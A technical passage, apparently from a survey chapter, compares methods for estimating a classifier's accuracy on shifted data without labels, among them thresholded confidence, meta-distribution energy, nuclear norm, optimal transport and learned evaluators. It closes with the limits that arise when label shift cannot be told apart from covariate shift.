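| Maximum mean discrepancy, with line | Below 7.6 | 10 |
| Fréchet distance, with line | 3.9 | Above 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences, with line | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance ties for the best result on held-out corruptions, but on natural shifts it does worse than average confidence used without fitting. A researcher who tested only on held-out corruptions could easily have chosen it.

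A distance doesn't show whether the features moved in a direction that affects the classifier's accuracy. Both moves in the two-Gaussian example put the inputs at a Fréchet distance of 4 from the clean inputs, but only one lowers accuracy. Common corruptions may lower accuracy by similar amounts at similar distances, but sketches and video frames may not follow this pattern.

The difference of confidences also predicts accuracy poorly in some cases. On ImageNet-A, the collection of misclassified pictures, its error was 38.9 points when the line was fitted to corruptions and 29.3 points when it was fitted to other natural shifts. The method helped much less for networks trained on heavily altered pictures, and not at all for one that combined two such training methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. Guillory and colleagues suspect that corruptions are poorly suited to fitting the line when a network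 has learned to resist them.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) raise a more general objection in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Simulating shifts that resemble the real one requires knowing a good deal about it, which users rarely do before deployment.

### A threshold on confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, needs labels only for clean data. It finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of clean validation images scoring below $t$ equals the classifier's error rate on them. The predicted error on new data is the share of new images that score below $t$. The score can be the highest class probability or the negative entropy of all the class probabilities.

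If a classifier gets eight of ten clean pictures right, the threshold goes between the second- and third-lowest confidences, so that the share of pictures below it equals the share of mistakes. If four of ten new pictures then fall below the threshold, the predicted accuracy is 60%. The prediction is correct if the two shares are also equal on the new data, even if the pictures below the threshold aren't the ones the classifier gets wrong.

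Overconfidence alone does not make this method less accurate if the pictures stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. With two classes, for example, dividing all the logits by a temperature changes the average confidence but not the thresholded estimate.

In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on shifts that included corruptions, re-collected datasets and new subpopulations. Later comparisons have produced much less consistent results.

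### Average energy and meta-distribution energy

A fitted line can also predict accuracy from the log-sum-exp score $S(x)$. *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation* (Peng, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses the energy $Z(x) = -S(x)$, averaged over the test set. As artificial fog on CIFAR-10 pictures gets thicker, the average energy rises and the accuracy falls. Each classifier needs its own line because the free function $c(x)$ differs between classifiers.

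Their main proposal is the meta-distribution energy (MDE). It applies a softmax to the energies of the $N$ pictures in the test set, rather than to the logits of the classes, and averages the negative logs of the results:

$$\text{MDE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}}$$

The logarithm of the fraction is $Z_i$ minus the log of the denominator, which is the same for every picture. With $\bar Z$ for the average energy,

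$$\text{MDE} = \log \sum_j e^{Z_j} - \bar Z = \log N + \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j e^{Z_j - \bar Z}\Big)$$

If every energy rises by 5, MDE stays the same. It therefore contains no information about the average energy, even though Peng and colleagues motivate it by pointing out that the average energy rises with the fog. The last term measures the spread of the energies. It is zero when they are all equal and close to half their variance when they differ little.

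A score based on spread does not always rise and fall with accuracy. Suppose a ten-class network assigns an energy of −11 to pictures it recognises and −7 to pictures it doesn't. It always classifies the first group correctly and guesses on the second.

| Share not recognised | Accuracy | Average energy | MDE − log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | −11.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 91% | −10.6 | 1.45 |
| 25% | 77.5% | −10.0 | 1.67 |
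| 50% | 55% | −9.0 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 19% | −7.4 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 10% | −7.0 | 0 |

The average energy follows accuracy exactly. MDE first rises and then falls, so it doesn't distinguish the perfect test set from the worst one. Real clean test sets nearly always contain some hard pictures, so they may start near the peak, where more corruption lowers both MDE and accuracy. The strong correlations that Peng and colleagues found would then depend on the networks and corruptions they used.

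The $\log N$ term makes scores from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. It is 1.61 lower for 2,000 pictures than for 10,000, which is nearly as large as the biggest difference in the table. The formula doesn't correct for this, so users should subtract $\log N$ or use test sets of the same size.

MDE is more sensitive than average energy to a single picture with unusually high energy, although Peng and colleagues describe it as a "smoother" summary of the dataset. If one picture in 10,000 has an energy 12 above all the others, the average energy rises by 0.001 and MDE by 2.85.

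They also credit it with built-in temperature scaling that removes overconfidence, but the default temperature is 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. With one network on CIFAR-10, the average error was 1.78 points at a temperature of 1, 1.72 at 0.01 and 9.50 at 10. The low error at 0.01 makes sense because the energy is then almost exactly minus the largest logit, and for confident predictions it is already close to that at a temperature of 1.

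### The theorem at temperature zero

Peng and colleagues present a theorem that connects MDE to the negative log-likelihood of the correct label, and through it to accuracy. For a picture $x_i$ with label $y_i$ and temperature $T$, they give the difference between the two as

$$\text{MDE}^i - \text{NLL}^i = \frac{f_{y_i}(x_i)}{T} - \max_j \frac{f_j(x_i)}{T}$$

as $T$ approaches zero. This is zero if the correct class has the largest logit and negative otherwise, so it shows whether the classifier is right.

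The proof starts with the MDE of a whole dataset, which contains a sum over all $N$ pictures. For a single picture, it replaces that sum with the picture's own term. This is the same as computing MDE for a dataset of one picture, where the softmax has a single entry equal to 1, so MDE is $-\log 1 = 0$ for every input. The left-hand side is then minus the NLL. At a temperature near zero, the NLL does show whether the label has the largest logit, but computing it requires the label. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the MDE of an unlabelled dataset to follow accuracy.

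### How well the energy scores predict accuracy

The experiments provide better support. Across corrupted versions of four image datasets, the rank correlation between MDE and accuracy was at least 0.981 for every network reported. For two text models on a sentence-pair task, it was 0.853 (BERT) and 0.846 (RoBERTa). The table compares scores by $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line explains, and by average error in percentage points on natural shifts.

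| Score | $R^2$, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, ImageNet | Error, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.954 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 16.1 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.901 | 8.5 | 11.8 | 17.0 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.895 | 8.2 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Average energy | 0.957 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| MDE | 0.973 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Average confidence tracks accuracy on corrupted images as closely as average energy does, but its error in predicting accuracy on natural shifts is three times as large. This may be due to how Peng and colleagues set up the comparison. They describe confidence scores as direct estimates of accuracy and the energy score, MDE, as the input to a regression, so MDE may have benefited from a fitted line that the confidence scores lacked.

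Even MDE's errors on natural ImageNet shifts ranged from 2.2 points on a re-collected test set to 8.4 points on ImageNet-A. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs enough types of artificial shift and can fail on adversarial inputs and strongly unbalanced classes.

### Newer networks and the spread of predictions across classes

The image networks in that study were all convolutional, mostly older designs such as VGG and ResNet. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 label-free scores on a wider range of networks, including CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies a picture by matching it with text descriptions of the classes. The scores included average energy but not MDE. The table gives $R^2$ for the fit between each score and accuracy, on ImageNet-C or on a set of "3D" corruptions, such as fog that varies with the distance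 to objects.

| Network and corruptions | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Average energy | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, ImageNet-C | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| ViT, ImageNet-C | 0.970 | 0.977 | 0.670 | 0.991 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-C | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.269 | 0.967 |
| CLIP (ViT), ImageNet-C | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.883 | 0.989 |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt), ImageNet-C | 0.964 | 0.976 | 0.758 | 0.964 |
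| ViT, 3D | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.081 | 0.975 |

Average energy predicts accuracy well for DenseNet, an older convolutional network, but poorly for several newer ones. For ViT on the 3D corruptions, average energy is almost unrelated to accuracy, while average confidence tracks it closely. Average confidence fails to predict accuracy for ConvNeXt. Hekler and colleagues found that ConvNeXt becomes less underconfident under corruption, which may explain the failure.

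The nuclear norm works well throughout. Put the class probabilities of all $N$ pictures into a matrix $P$ with one row per picture and one column per class. The score is the sum of the matrix's singular values, $\|P\|_*$, scaled to be at most 1:

$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(N, K)\, N}}$$

With ten classes and many pictures, the normalized nuclear norm of the predictions is 1 for a classifier that is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally often. It is 0.32 for one that is certain every picture is a cat, and 0.10 for one that gives every class the same probability. The cat classifier's average confidence is also 1, so the nuclear norm can reveal a collapse onto one class when average confidence can't. But a classifier that confidently swaps cats with dogs and lorries with ships still scores 1, despite being wrong on all four classes.

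Another of the 12 scores uses optimal transport to estimate the error from the class frequencies in the training data. The estimate is the smallest share of the predicted probability that must be moved between classes to turn the predictions into definite labels with those frequencies. If half the training pictures were cats and the classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the new ones with full confidence, the estimated error is 40%. The score's $R^2$ averaged 0.971 over all the networks and datasets, against 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.863 for average confidence.

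These scores work less well when the classes in the new data really are unbalanced. Deng and colleagues made some classes rarer in the corrupted sets. The nuclear norm and optimal transport stayed useful as long as the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but became less reliable below that ratio. The imbalance hardly affected average confidence.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares a similar optimal-transport estimate with average confidence. As the detector's predicted class frequencies moved away from their usual values, the transport estimate stayed stable, with most errors below 10 points, while average confidence was more sensitive. One would expect this if the true class frequencies stay close to those in training.

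Energy is less reliable for choosing the best of several models on one unlabelled dataset than for tracking one model over many datasets. Deng and colleagues ranked up to 270 models, including 90 vision-language models. Average energy had a mean rank correlation with accuracy of 0.42, and of −0.23 on ImageNetV2. The free function makes energies hard to compare across models. The nuclear norm reached 0.88. Thresholded confidence reached 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.55 on datasets with real-world shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital.

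### Anchors in logit space

Instead of choosing a formula in advance, one can learn from clean data which outputs tend to be right. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, place several hundred or more reference points, called anchors, in the space of logit vectors. Anchor $j$ has a position $a_j$, a strength $p_j$ that can be positive or negative, and a parameter $v_j$ that sets how quickly its influence fades. The probability that the classifier is right about a picture with logits $z$ is

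$$\sigma\Big(\sum_j p_j\, e^{-v_j^2\, d(z, a_j)^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training adjusts the anchors to predict which clean validation pictures the classifier gets right. The estimate for a new dataset is the average of these probabilities. A picture far from every anchor gets the probability of a random guess.

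The table gives average errors in percentage points. MNIST-M consists of digits blended into coloured photographs, and Office-31 shows office objects from three sources.

| Test set | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
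| ImageNetV2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| MNIST-M | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office-31 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |

Anchors avoid the very large errors on Office-31, but simpler methods beat them on both corrupted datasets and on ImageNetV2. Results are also hard to compare across papers. Thresholded confidence has an error of 0.8 points on ImageNetV2 in this table, whereas Peng and colleagues report errors between 6.9 and 8.8 on three versions of that test set.

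Liu and colleagues argue that the softmax loses useful information that the logits keep. Their own analysis weakens this argument because it shows that the average logit barely varies, as explained earlier, so the probabilities determine the logits almost completely. The angle $d$ discards the length of the logit vector. If a two-class model's logits average exactly zero, the vector can point in only two directions, so the estimate depends only on how often the model predicts each class. The estimate can still be useful when the model is less reliable about one class than the other.

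### A learned evaluator for new models

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, train one small network, MetaEvaluator, to estimate the accuracy of many models. Its inputs are three distances, including the Fréchet distance, between a model's features on its training data and on the new data. A short vector of numbers describes the model. For an unfamiliar model, the method keeps the network fixed and adjusts only this vector. It does this using labelled datasets on which it can measure the model's accuracy, so only the final dataset is unlabelled.

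Pham and colleagues trained the evaluator on synthetic data consisting of 2.5 million images edited by a diffusion model and 3.4 million questions paired with database queries. On image classifiers not used in its training, its average error was 3.8 points, compared with 16.6 for the difference of confidences, 17.5 for thresholded confidence and 11.8 for a regression on feature distance. On language models that translate questions into database queries, its average error was 3.7 points. Using the same three distances to find the most similar labelled datasets and averaging a model's results on them gave an error of 10.2 points on both tasks, so much of the gain comes from learning how distances relate to accuracy.

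They also tested five language models using only their text output, and computed the distances with a separate text encoder. The error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.1, 4.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, all models from late 2025. The difference of confidences had an average error of 17 points across the five models. These are good results for feature distances, which did badly in Guillory and colleagues' study. The much wider range of training shifts probably helps. The results don't show how well the evaluator would do on a kind of shift unlike any in its training data.

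### The same pictures with different labels

No score, learned or designed, can predict accuracy under every shift. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the clean data. Pointed ears appear in 90% of the cat pictures and 30% of the dog pictures, and a classifier labels a picture "cat" if it shows pointed ears and "dog" otherwise. Its accuracy is 80%. In a new unlabelled set, the share of pictures with pointed ears has dropped from 60% to 36%, and two explanations fit this drop equally well.

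| What changed | What stayed the same | Share of cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats became rarer (label shift) | How often each animal has pointed ears | 10% | 72% |
| Pointed ears became rarer (covariate shift) | How often pointed or other ears belong to a cat | 35% | 83% |

Both cases have the same inputs, so they also have the same logits, features and every score computed from them. A method that relies on these gives the same accuracy estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. If the labels can change in any way, the true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

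Garg and colleagues prove in general that one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data only if one's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $p(y \mid x)$ for that data. This holds even with perfect knowledge of the clean distribution and of the new inputs. If two possibilities remain, they give different label probabilities for some inputs, and some classifier's accuracy depends on which is true. Afrin and Shihab's result about calibration is similar.

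Each method therefore relies on something staying the same under the shift.

| Method | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Weighting by the density ratio | How labels depend on inputs |
| Difference of confidences, no line | The gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Thresholded confidence | The threshold that gives the right error rate |
| Any score with a fitted line | The relation between score and accuracy found on the labelled sets |
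| Optimal transport | The class frequencies |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most research on this problem makes strong assumptions about where the change comes from. It addresses cases where the population and data quality change together, as when a hospital starts seeing older patients in the same month its scanner develops a fault.

A small labelled sample avoids these assumptions. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen labelled pictures is off by about 3.2 points on average, whatever the shift. This error is smaller than the 5.0 points for the difference of confidences on natural ImageNet shifts, or the 5.5 points for MDE. Label-free estimates are most useful where even 100 labels can't be obtained, for example because privacy rules bar annotators from seeing the data, or where conditions change faster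 than people can label.
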